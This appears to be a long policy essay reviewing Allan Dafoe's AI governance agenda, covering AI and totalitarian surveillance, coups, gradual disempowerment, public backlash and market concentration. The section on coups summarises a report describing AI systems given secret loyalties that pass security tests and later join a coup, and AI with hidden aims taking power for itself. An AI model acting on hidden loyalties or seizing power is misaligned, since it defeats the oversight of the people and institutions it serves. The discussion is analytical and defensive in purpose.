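Many of these technologies can also have the opposite effect. Software that detects insincerity could help an interrogator, but Dafoe suggests it could also make public figures more sincere, or better at deceiving themselves. AI that selects people's news could divide them into camps or show them better counterarguments. In his later chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe notes that the telegraph let governments control distant ambassadors and ship captains, while the printing press and modern encryption made central control harder. He thinks it is too early to say whether AI will strengthen the state.

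Since late 2022, people have been able to ask a chatbot to explain a bill or compare party programs. Dafoe had expected such personal advisors to arrive late because they seemed to require something close to AGI, and that delay would have given governments a head start. But an advisor only helps citizens if they can trust it, and a government or company that controls it could use it to persuade them.

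### The argument for robust totalitarianism

Dafoe's reasons for fearing robust totalitarianism are spread over several short passages. Together they make roughly this argument:

1. Digital traces, sensors and lie detection will show a government who opposes it and what they are planning.
2. AI will make it cheap to act on that knowledge across a whole population.
3. Autonomous weapons will let a ruler use force without the consent of officers and soldiers.
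4. A leader could acquire these powers in a democracy as well as in a dictatorship.
5. Once a leader has them, nobody at home or abroad will be able to remove the regime.

Surveillance used to require a lot of labor. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of some 16 million people, and it still did not prevent the protests that brought down the regime. AI can read messages and watch cameras for much less money, so the argument is strong for surveillance. Lie detection has a much weaker scientific record than face recognition, but an unreliable lie detector could still frighten people.

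The claim about officers also has some historical support. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu, and his government fell the same day. But one refusal may not be enough. Earlier that year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and other commanders took his place. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds fell to coups and only about a tenth to popular uprisings. Weapons that could not be used in a coup might therefore protect a dictator better than cameras in the streets. But people still have to build, program and repair those weapons, and a ruler would depend on their cooperation unless AI did that work too.

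Dafoe says little about how a leader would acquire such powers in a democracy. In the *Handbook* chapter, he argues that where citizens and authorities have reached an uneasy balance, new opportunities for control will probably favor the state. But his example shows that democracies can respond, since Congress passed new rules on domestic surveillance after Edward Snowden revealed secret American surveillance programs.

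The last step is the most speculative, and without it the government would be terrible but not permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Dafoe cites on the danger of global totalitarianism, argued in 2008 that totalitarian regimes tend to soften when the leader changes, and that freer, richer countries discredit them. AI could help a regime choose and watch its future leaders, but the regime would still have foreign rivals unless one state ruled the world or every major power became totalitarian.

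Dafoe also sees possible benefits in extreme surveillance. It could help countries check that others are keeping an agreement on AI, or stop someone from building a technology that could destroy the world. Any system that could do this reliably would also be very useful to a tyrant.

### Evidence on surveillance

The most detailed evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps an autocratic government keep control, and whether its purchases help AI firms innovate. They combined data on 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, almost three million government contracts, and the software records of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. The contracts included 28,023 between these firms and police or other security agencies.

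Security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When a prefecture's unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases tended to rise by about 0.2 standard deviations. Another factor, such as economic growth, might have caused both, so the researchers also looked only at the variation in unrest predicted by local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Bad weather can keep people at home but is unlikely to affect police purchases directly. The estimated effect was then larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

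It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because places with more unrest bought more of it. The researchers therefore studied periods when the weather favored unrest. Where security agencies had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought more surveillance cameras, the effect was about half as large. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so general enthusiasm for new technology probably does not explain the result.

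This finding is less secure than the one on purchases. It is borderline statistically significant in the simplest version of the analysis, and prefectures that bought the technology may also have adopted other repressive measures. The researchers checked police hiring, past unrest and local politicians' career incentives, and none of these explained the finding. Their data depend on reports of local unrest, which they argue China's censors have generally not targeted.

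Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs. This is a modest version of what Dafoe feared, because a government with fewer officers on the street has fewer who might refuse an order.

The firms benefited as well. Two years after its first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, including commercial ones, an increase of 48.6%. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, although the data include only 176 export deals. Repression and innovation can thus support each other, although economists have often expected autocracy to stifle innovation.

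Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI. The data predate chatbots and come from a state that was already authoritarian, so they provide little evidence about whether AI could turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Democracies also use AI surveillance. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found it in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. This gap may partly reflect wealth, since rich countries can afford more technology. The figures also do not measure how governments use the technology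 or whether courts and legislatures restrain them.

### Coups without officers

Facial recognition still leaves a ruler dependent on the people who carry out orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what would happen if AI could replace those people. Their report, which the research organization Forethought published, is the fullest treatment of Dafoe's point about officers' consent. They describe three ways in which a small group could seize power:

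- A head of state or military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties. Military robots might pass every security test and then take part in a coup after the army has deployed them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and use it to gain power until they could take over the state.

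Dafoe's remark was about a dictator who already controls the army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider established democracies and people who hold no public office, such as company executives.

A conspiracy that needs fewer people is much less likely to fail. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that all 20 keep quiet is about 36%. If AI reduces the number of officers needed to two, the chance rises to about 90%.

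The report recommends that developers make their systems refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several parties. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. An AI that refused an unlawful order would serve the same purpose as an officer who refuses one now, provided nobody could first retrain it to obey.

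The danger is greater if the plotters' AI is far ahead of everyone else's. If several companies and agencies have similar systems, they can use them to detect or resist a plot. The plotters would also have to trust their AI to run the state, with few human subordinates to check it. If the AI had hidden aims, it might take power for itself. That risk could deter some plotters. Better methods for making AI obedient would reduce the risk and so make a coup by humans easier, unless developers also limited which orders AI would follow.

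### Voting pledges and encrypted searches

Dafoe illustrates collective action with an American who prefers a third-party candidate but will vote for her only if 40% of other voters promise to do the same. Suppose 45 of every 100 voters like this candidate best, but 40 of those 45 plan to vote for someone else because they expect her to lose. If all 45 make the conditional pledge, they can find out that she has enough support. She wins if the other 55 votes then split 30 to 25 between the main parties.

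AI would be more useful for finding potential supporters than for counting their pledges, which does not require advanced AI. It could, for instance, search social media for political positions that no party represents. However, in a secret ballot nobody can check whether people keep their pledges, and a repressive government could use the register as a list of opponents.

Cryptography might help with this kind of problem, because it can let someone answer one question about people's data without seeing the rest. Dafoe hopes it could also let police search for evidence of crimes with less loss of privacy. One method he mentions is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

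Suppose someone has robbed three banks, and the police want to know which phones were near all three. Ordinarily they might request three lists, each with thousands of innocent people on it. An encrypted search could work like this:

1. The phone company replaces each phone number with a code. For each robbery, it encrypts a 1 if the phone was nearby and a 0 if it was not.
2. A court's computer adds up the three encrypted numbers for each phone without being able to read them. It subtracts the total from 3 and multiplies the result by a secret random number.
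3. The police, who hold the decryption key, decrypt the result.
4. If the result for a phone is 0, the police can ask the court to order the phone company to identify its owner.

If *n* is the number of robberies the phone was near and *r* is the random number, the police see *r*(3 − *n*). A phone near all three gives 0, one near two gives *r*, and one near none gives 3*r*. In a real system, the arithmetic wraps around at a very large prime number, so every result except 0 looks equally random. The police learn which phones were near all three banks and nothing about where the others were.

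The phone company still knows where its customers were, and the police could read everything if the court's computer gave them the original encrypted numbers. If a government replaced the three robberies with three protests, the same search would find the most committed protesters. Encryption can enforce a rule, but an independent court or legislature has to make sure the rule is acceptable, and a totalitarian government would have removed those institutions.

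Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues, including Garfinkel and Dafoe, developed this approach in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). Their starting point is that someone who receives a copy of data can use it for any purpose. They describe five protections, which the bank example can illustrate:

- *Input privacy* hides the original data, as the encryption does.
- *Output privacy* limits what people can infer from the result, as the random number does.
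- *Input verification* confirms that the phone company supplied genuine records.
- *Output verification* confirms that the court's computer did the agreed calculation.
- *Flow governance* controls who can change the rules, for instance by dividing authority between the police and the court.

Three years later, Bluemke, Garfinkel, Trask and Tantum Collins applied these methods to AI governance. For example, outside auditors might be able to examine a company's model without the company handing it over. This research is useful, but it is more about scrutinizing AI developers than about the state surveillance Dafoe had in mind.

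### Why rulers need citizens

Rulers need citizens to work and pay taxes as well as to serve in the military, which gives rulers a reason to listen to what citizens want. The agenda contains only a small part of this argument, in the remark about officers. In the *Handbook* chapter, Dafoe suggests that people became better off and freer after the industrial revolution because machines made their labor more valuable, and because powerful countries needed educated, free and supportive citizens. AI could end this trend if it mostly replaces human labor and lets governments manage without their citizens' support.

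*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the argument to the economy and culture as well as the state. People influence all three deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence simply because none of the three can function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people could lose it even if no AI system ever tried to take power.

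Suppose a government has revenue of 100, of which 80 comes from taxes on people's work. If a crackdown makes people work a tenth less, the government loses 8. If taxes on work later supply only 20, with AI companies paying most of the rest, the same crackdown costs the government only 2, even though its aims haven't changed. AI could also replace some of the police and soldiers who might refuse to carry out the crackdown, and write laws too complicated for citizens to challenge.

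In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may live comfortably and still vote. But politicians rely on AI to advise them and draft laws, and protest no longer puts much pressure on the government. In the worse outcome, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, or the state treats its citizens as a nuisance and takes away their basic freedoms.

The theory's main historical comparison is with rentier states, which can live off oil or other resources without taxing their people much. This comparison only partly supports it. Norway became rich from oil and remained democratic, probably because its institutions were already strong. In a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for resource wealth to promote dictatorship, although other researchers have found one in recent decades. But every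 oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, so history contains no test of a state that needs hardly anyone.

Critics could reply that different parts of society keep one another in check. For example, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this only shifts the problem, because people would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on their taxes. Their argument is weaker if people own shares in AI companies themselves. They would then depend less on the government, although it could still confiscate the shares.

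Even if AI did most of the work, its owners might keep control, leaving a few humans with a great deal of power and the rest with very little. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push owners to delegate more decisions to AI, which would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. This is the least certain part of their case, because owners who accept slightly lower profits to keep control may survive if their rivals' AI systems make expensive mistakes.

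*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people lose power. Progress could slow if consumers became too poor to buy what AI produces, or if unrest discouraged investment. But AI companies might find enough customers among governments and other businesses.

The speed of the change also matters. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe used the history of electricity to argue that general purpose technologies change military power slowly and most benefit countries with a strong industrial base. Governments may therefore need skilled workers for a long time, unless AI can soon replace them too. However, the paper is about military strength, not rulers' power over their own citizens.

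Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing the revenue it generates and requiring humans to make critical decisions. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment. One difficulty is that countries which limit AI may become poorer and weaker than those that do not.

### Value erosion

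Dafoe calls this kind of difficulty value erosion. Suppose two delivery firms both give their drivers humane hours, and each earns a profit of 10. If only one abandons humane hours, it can cut its prices and earn 14, while the other earns 5. If both abandon them, each earns 9. Each owner cares about their drivers and considers humane hours worth 2 in profit.

| | Rival keeps humane hours | Rival abandons them |
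|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps humane hours | 10 + 2 = 12 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Owner abandons them | 14 | 9 |

Each owner does better by abandoning humane hours, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with 9, although they could have had 12.

Caring more about the drivers does not necessarily help. An owner who valued humane hours at 6 would always keep them, but she would earn only 5 in profit while her rival earned 14. The rival could invest the difference and eventually buy her firm. An enforceable agreement would solve the problem for these two firms, but it would also have to cover any new competitor.

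Dafoe finds the same reasoning in notes Mark Zuckerberg prepared for an appearance before Congress. If anyone suggested breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to reply that this would strengthen Chinese companies. The argument may also have been convenient for Facebook, so claims that competition leaves no choice deserve some suspicion.

A common objection is that people's lives have improved despite centuries of economic and military competition. Dafoe replies that farming did not obviously improve people's lives, and that later gains may have depended on the value of human labor. *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by Morgan MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, applies the idea to competition between states. It says that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people", a line that Kulveit and colleagues quote. An apparently useful invention can therefore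 make people worse off if it gives unequal societies an advantage.

Value erosion and gradual disempowerment often occur together, but either could happen alone. For example, the delivery firms sacrifice humane hours even though they still need their drivers, and a world government without rivals could neglect its citizens if AI did all the work it needed. A global agreement might prevent value erosion, but it would not make governments depend on their citizens again. Dafoe warns that giving global institutions too much power could also lead to totalitarianism.

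### What became of the six factors

Surveillance has received the most empirical study. Economists have examined whether it strengthens authoritarian governments, while GovAI researchers have pursued a narrower version of the idea of privacy-preserving surveillance. Others have studied repression, especially in work on coups, but this work relies on scenarios because no government has yet replaced most of its soldiers with AI.

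In research on the control of wealth, economists measure how AI affects income, and Kulveit and colleagues theorize about how it affects government, but little evidence connects the two effects. MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe studied the related question of competition between states.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive 19 language models were with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that worked best also tended to make them less accurate. The experiments measured changes in individual opinions and did not test whether a government could use such models to stay in power.

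Researchers have given much less attention to personal advisors and collective action as sources of political power. The closest work is on deliberation. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported in 2024 that an AI system could write statements of a group's shared views that participants preferred to those written by human mediators. Such a system may help people agree, but the study did not test whether they can organize against a government that is watching them. Almost no one seems to have studied conditional voting pledges, although they need much less advanced technology than most of Dafoe's other examples.

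## Public opinion and political backlash

People who lose income or influence to AI may still have a vote. In section 4.3 of the agenda, Dafoe argues that public opinion has been a powerful force in technology policy and does not simply reflect what elites want. He asks what kinds of public reaction AI could provoke, and whether they would lead to "overly reactive policy and regulation". His historical examples are the Soviet satellite Sputnik, nuclear energy and genetically modified (GM) crops.

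### Sputnik, nuclear power and GM crops

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. US intelligence already knew about Soviet progress. President Eisenhower, who did not want a space race, tried and failed to persuade Americans that the satellite was unimportant. Within months the government created ARPA, the military research agency now called DARPA, and NASA followed later in 1958.

But much of the pressure on Eisenhower came from other members of the elite. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic Senate majority leader, opened hearings that November, and the armed services had their own reasons to want more money for missiles. Public anxiety helped them win an argument they were already having with the president. The resulting policy was not obviously bad either, since ARPA later paid for the network that grew into the internet.

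Nuclear energy is a clearer case. In 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters voted against opening a finished nuclear plant that their government supported, and it has never operated. Elsewhere, public opinion was only one of several factors that held nuclear energy back. American reactor orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island, largely because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

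Public distrust of GM crops had different results in Europe and the United States. European governments stopped approving new GM crops in the late 1990s, and many EU countries still ban their cultivation. Many Americans also told pollsters that they distrusted GM food, but US farmers now plant GM varieties on more than 90% of their corn and soybean land.

AI may be harder to stop than either technology. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that nuclear energy was useful but not crucial, since Austria could burn gas instead. A country that gave up AI might fall behind in almost every industry, so its government would have more reason to resist public opposition.

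### Attitudes, salience and mobilization

In the introduction to section 4, Dafoe asks how public opinion is likely to be "activated and expressed". This concerns mobilization, meaning what people do about their opinions, such as protesting, striking or changing their vote. An attitude is only what someone thinks when asked. Salience, or how much the issue matters to that person compared with other issues, comes between attitude and mobilization.

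Germany's nuclear policy shows the difference between public opinion and political backlash. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's reactors, although most Germans opposed this. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, huge crowds demonstrated, and the Greens took the conservative stronghold of Baden-Württemberg. That summer, parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022. Most Germans had disliked nuclear power all along, but the accident made the issue urgent, and an experienced protest movement was ready to organize them.

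An unpopular position can be politically safe if few voters care about the issue. Suppose 70 of every 100 voters want stricter rules for AI and 30 do not. Two of the 70 would change their vote over this, and so would five of the 30, perhaps because those five work for AI companies. A candidate who sides with the majority gains two votes and loses five.

*Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2017) cites a 2017 Pew survey in which 85% of Americans already favored policies to restrict machines to hazardous jobs, though no such policy followed.

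### Robots and votes

Dafoe cites three studies suggesting that automation was already affecting politics. In one, Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda analyzed surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012 and found that people whose jobs were easier to automate expressed more support for redistribution. This is a correlation, and it does not show how anyone voted.

*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) found that left-wing parties did not gain from automation, although they should have if those workers had voted for redistribution. It covered 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. The researchers counted a region as more exposed if many of its people had worked in industries that later bought a lot of robots, such as carmaking. An economic boom might affect both robot purchases and votes, so they predicted each country's purchases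 from those of the same industries in other countries.

The radical right's share of the vote was 1.8 percentage points higher in regions where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher. This difference is large, since these parties averaged only 5.7% of the vote. The estimate compares regions in the same election, so it cannot measure how much robots contributed to the radical right's rise across a whole country.

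Anelli and colleagues also analyzed how almost 100,000 individuals voted. Earlier research had classified people by their current job, which makes a car worker who lost his job to a robot and became a cleaner appear safe from automation. The researchers instead estimated which jobs a person of the same age, gender, education and region would probably have had in the early 1990s, and how easily machines could do those jobs. They combined this with the pace of robot adoption in the person's country to measure exposure to automation. A one standard deviation increase in exposure raised the probability of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points, or by 1.3 points with a different measure of the threat to each occupation.

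This method's weakness is that education affects the exposure score and may also affect votes for reasons unrelated to robots. When the researchers controlled for social class and values, the larger estimate fell by about a quarter but remained statistically significant. Those controls may remove part of the real effect, because losing a good job can change someone's values.

The strongest later test is Anelli, Colantone and Stanig's *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021). The effect remained after they controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, cultural traditionalism and globalization. According to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suspects the reaction favored the right partly because of the decline of labor unions, which had connected industrial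 workers to left-wing parties. The researchers present automation as one cause among many, and Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right* also gives it a subsidiary role.

Frey, Berger and Chen's 2018 version of *Political machinery* found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in US local labor markets that had adopted more robots, after controlling for offshoring and trade. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if robot exposure had not increased in the years just before the election. According to Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018), 10% lower exposure would have been enough for her to win Michigan.

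The correlation is more convincing than the counterfactual. Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, so almost anything that helped him slightly could have decided the election. The calculation also changes only the number of robots, although factories without robots might have closed, which could also have cost Clinton votes. The researchers advise interpreting the findings with care.

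People may react to automation by turning against immigrants rather than the technology. Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had to propose layoffs at a company. They proposed laying off more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. If people respond to AI in the same way, politicians who watch only for protests against AI companies could miss much of the reaction.

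### GovAI's surveys

GovAI began its own survey work while Dafoe was finishing the agenda. Baobao Zhang, then a doctoral student at Yale and a GovAI affiliate, told the Future of Life Institute that the team surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. The Centre for the Governance of AI (2019) published the results in a report by Zhang and Dafoe. About 82% of respondents thought AI and robots needed careful management. They prioritized data privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and digital manipulation.

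The survey also gave reason to treat such answers with caution. Respondents considered every AI problem on the list at least somewhat important, but they rated harm from AI less likely within ten years than any other global risk Zhang and Dafoe asked about. They had more confidence in technology companies (41%) than in the federal government (27%) to manage AI in the public interest.

*What Does the Public Think About AI* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a later GovAI review, covers research mainly from the US and Britain. It also uses a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, chiefly to describe how researchers conduct surveys. Most people expected AI to increase unemployment, but only a minority feared for their own job. In YouGov's regular polls, the share of British adults worried that their type of work would be automated in their lifetime rose from 18% in 2019 to 25% in 2024,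 and the American share rose from 23% in 2021 to 33%.

In several of the studies that Dreksler and colleagues review, people worried about automation were more likely than others to support unemployment benefits or protection for workers, but not more likely to support education and retraining. Studies that measured how automatable people's jobs were found a similar pattern, though less consistently. This partly supports Thewissen and Rueda, and it suggests that a government that responded to layoffs mainly with training courses could disappoint the people it was trying to help.

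The quality of the surveys varies. Of the 112 studies in the database, only 18% used random samples of the population, while 43% recruited people online without adjusting for who took part. The review found no long-running American survey dedicated to attitudes toward AI.

### Job fears in 2026

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Britain. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 people in April 2026, along with separate samples of students and employers.

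| Group | AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | Regulate AI companies closely, even if it slows development |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 57% | 22% | 66% |
| Workers | 54% | 23% | 65% |
| University students | 55% | 34% | 63% |
| Employers | 37% | 10% | 66% |

Pessimism about jobs in general was already common. In May 2023, 64% of British adults told YouGov, in response to a milder question, that automation would destroy more jobs than it created. In the 2026 survey, 38% of workers worried that AI would replace their own job. That figure is not directly comparable with YouGov's 25% in 2024, because YouGov asked all adults about their type of work over a lifetime.

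Graduates were more likely than other workers to worry about their own jobs (45% compared with 34%). Industrial robots mostly threatened people with less education, so a backlash against AI may take a different political form. Graduates vote more often and are less likely to support the radical right. They may also get the attention of journalists and politicians more easily, since many of them are also graduates in exposed occupations.

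Americans seem about as pessimistic as the British about AI's effect on jobs. In a January 2026 survey that King's College London uses for comparison, 35% of Americans thought AI would create enough new jobs to replace those lost, against 28% in Britain. Across 26 countries, however, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

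The figure on civil unrest attracted headlines, but it measures whether people expect unrest, and a student who expects it may not intend to take part.

### Effects on elections and laws

Candidates who made automation a central issue have not done well. Benoît Hamon, the French Socialist who proposed a tax on robots, won 6% of the vote in the 2017 presidential election. Andrew Yang, who campaigned for the US Democratic nomination on a basic income for people who would lose their jobs to machines, withdrew in February 2020 after the second contest. Both ran before chatbots made AI familiar, and the studies of robots and voting also cover elections before then.

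Small, organized groups have achieved more. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019 after a campaign by civil liberties groups, although a Pew survey that year found that most Americans trusted the police to use the technology responsibly. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, without any new law.

The closest thing to a Sputnik moment may have been a dispute over British school exams in August 2020. The pandemic had prevented students from taking the exams, so the government used an algorithm to adjust the grades their teachers had predicted. It lowered almost 40% of the grades in England. Students protested outside the education ministry, and ministers abandoned the algorithm within days. The algorithm was a simple statistical model rather than advanced AI, but the harm was sudden, the victims knew who they were,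 and ministers could easily reverse the decision. A gradual decline in hiring has none of these features, and a graduate who gets no interviews seldom knows whether AI is the reason.

In July 2025, US senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Several large technology companies had supported it. The vote is consistent with Dafoe's claim, because most Americans want AI regulated. But state governors and child-safety groups had also lobbied against the provision, and their influence is hard to separate from that of voters.

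### Predicting the reaction to a shock

GovAI studied what the public thinks about AI more fully than it studied most of the agenda's other political questions. It ran a large survey and later reviewed other surveys. Mobilization received much less attention. Political scientists have studied it in the case of industrial robots, but there is little comparable work on AI. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 88% of questions were about what people knew or believed, 4% were about emotions and 7% were about behavior. In *Public Opinion Toward AI*, Zhang calls for more research on how attitudes shape behavior.

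Dafoe had suggested anticipating the public's reaction by asking people about scenarios and by studying groups that had already suffered a shock, such as losing their jobs. Zhang tried something close to the scenario method in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022). In three experiments, she gave American workers information about how automation threatens jobs. They came to see automation as a bigger threat, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. The experiments could not reproduce the experience of being laid off, so the results may be a poor guide to what workers would do in a real crisis.

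Surveys also record opinions before politicians, unions and newspapers have told people whom to blame. If banks dismissed 100,000 clerks in a year, the clerks might blame AI companies, the banks, the government or foreign workers, and each answer would help a different party. Researchers could learn more by following the same people over several years, starting before any of them lose their jobs. Most surveys in the database instead cover the whole adult population, and too few people in it have lost work to AI to be studied separately.

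## AI companies, market power and the state

Public pressure gives governments one reason to restrain AI companies, but governments also want those companies' technology for their armies and economies. In section 5 of the agenda, Dafoe asks whether a few firms will capture most of the value from AI, and what countries without such firms will do about it. In section 6.2, he asks when a state might take control of AI research.

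### Why Dafoe expected an oligopoly

Dafoe gives three reasons to expect an international oligopoly in AI, meaning a market that a few sellers dominate. First, developing a service costs a lot, but supplying it to one more customer costs little. Second, customers bring data, which improves the product and attracts more customers. Third, firms gain from being close to one another, as in Silicon Valley.

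High fixed costs keep the number of firms small, but they don't guarantee that those firms make large profits. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and one cent to run for each answer, and customers want a trillion answers. A single provider would have to charge two cents per answer to cover its costs. If four providers split the market equally, each would have to charge five cents, so a firm that gets ahead can undercut the others. But once four firms have built equally good models, they may cut prices to little more than one cent per answer, and then none of them would recover its $10 billion.

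The fixed costs of AI are now very high. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists planned capital spending for the year of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Few other companies could afford this, and it has not clearly paid off. Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

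AI costs more to run than ordinary software, and agents that may work on one task for hours raise the cost further. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. High running costs weaken the advantage of size, because a firm with twice as many customers needs nearly twice as many chips to serve them.

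The loop in which users supply data that improves products has also mattered less than he expected. OpenAI and Anthropic had no mass-market product when they trained their first large models, while Meta had billions of users and is not among the three leading developers today. Models learn mainly from public text, material that developers license or commission, and practice problems that a computer can check. Customer data may matter more for agents, since a company whose agents do millions of office tasks can see where they fail. His prediction of clustering has been more accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, near Google's headquarters, although much of Google DeepMind works in London. China has clusters in Beijing and Hangzhou.

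Chinese developers are the main reason to doubt that a few firms will capture most of the value. They publish the weights of their best models (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with enough computing power can run them. These models trail the best American ones by some months. An American lab can therefore charge a high price only for what its newest models do better, and only until an open model catches up.

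Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, then GovAI's lead on the economics of AI, argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several. No such monopoly has formed, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete to offer the most capable models. Markets further up the supply chain are more concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest features. Dafoe was right that few firms would lead, but so far chip companies have profited more reliably than AI developers.

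### AI nationalism and national champions

Dafoe expected countries that felt shut out of this market to turn to AI nationalism, the investor Ian Hogarth's term for a state policy of building up and protecting domestic AI firms for national advantage. A national champion is a firm that the government favors in this way. A strategic asset is a good or technology that needs the state's attention because private buyers and sellers would neglect the national interest in it. A government can support a champion that makes nothing strategic, such as a loss-making airline, or depend on a strategic asset that no domestic firm produces, as most countries do with advanced chips.

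The economic case for national champions comes from strategic trade theory. Suppose a French lab and a Korean lab are each deciding whether to build a model for a market that can support only one of them. A lab that builds alone earns 100, but if both build, each loses 10. Now suppose France promises its lab a subsidy of 15. The French lab will build whatever the Korean lab does, because with the subsidy it earns 5 even if both build. The Korean lab therefore stays out, and France gains a firm that earns 100 before the subsidy. But if Korea offers the same subsidy, both labs build, and each country is 10 worse off than if neither lab had built.

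To benefit from supporting domestic AI companies, a government has to back the right firm and keep the profits at home. In 2017 China's government named Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to a "national team" for AI, but DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model alarmed American investors in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund. Dafoe asked whether a country like Canada could keep the returns on its investments in AI, or whether talent would move to Silicon Valley. In one discouraging case, the American software company ServiceNow bought Element AI, a Montreal company that had received public money, in 2020.

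### What makes an asset strategic

Officials apply the word "strategic" to almost anything they want to protect. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a stricter test:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is how much an asset contributes to a country's economy or armed forces. The externality is the gain or loss to the country that firms, or individual branches of the military, ignore when they make decisions. "Nationalization" is the extent to which that gain or loss falls on one country and not on its rivals; the term does not refer to state ownership here.

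Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Every army needs machine guns, but almost any country can make or buy them, so they need no special attention from the state. Basic science produces large benefits that no firm can capture, but rival countries share those benefits because the research is published.

Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality:

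- *Cumulative*: early leaders become very hard to catch, as in jet engines, so private firms invest too little to break in.
- *Infrastructure*: an asset improves many other industries, as railroads did, and its makers collect only part of the benefit.
- *Dependency*: a few suppliers could cut a country off. In the First World War, a British blockade kept Germany from importing the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives.

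A new factory for advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and manufacturers learn to avoid defects by producing in volume, so a country that falls behind struggles to catch up. Better chips improve cars, phones and weapons as well as AI. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, so a Chinese blockade of the island could cut the rest of the world off from them.

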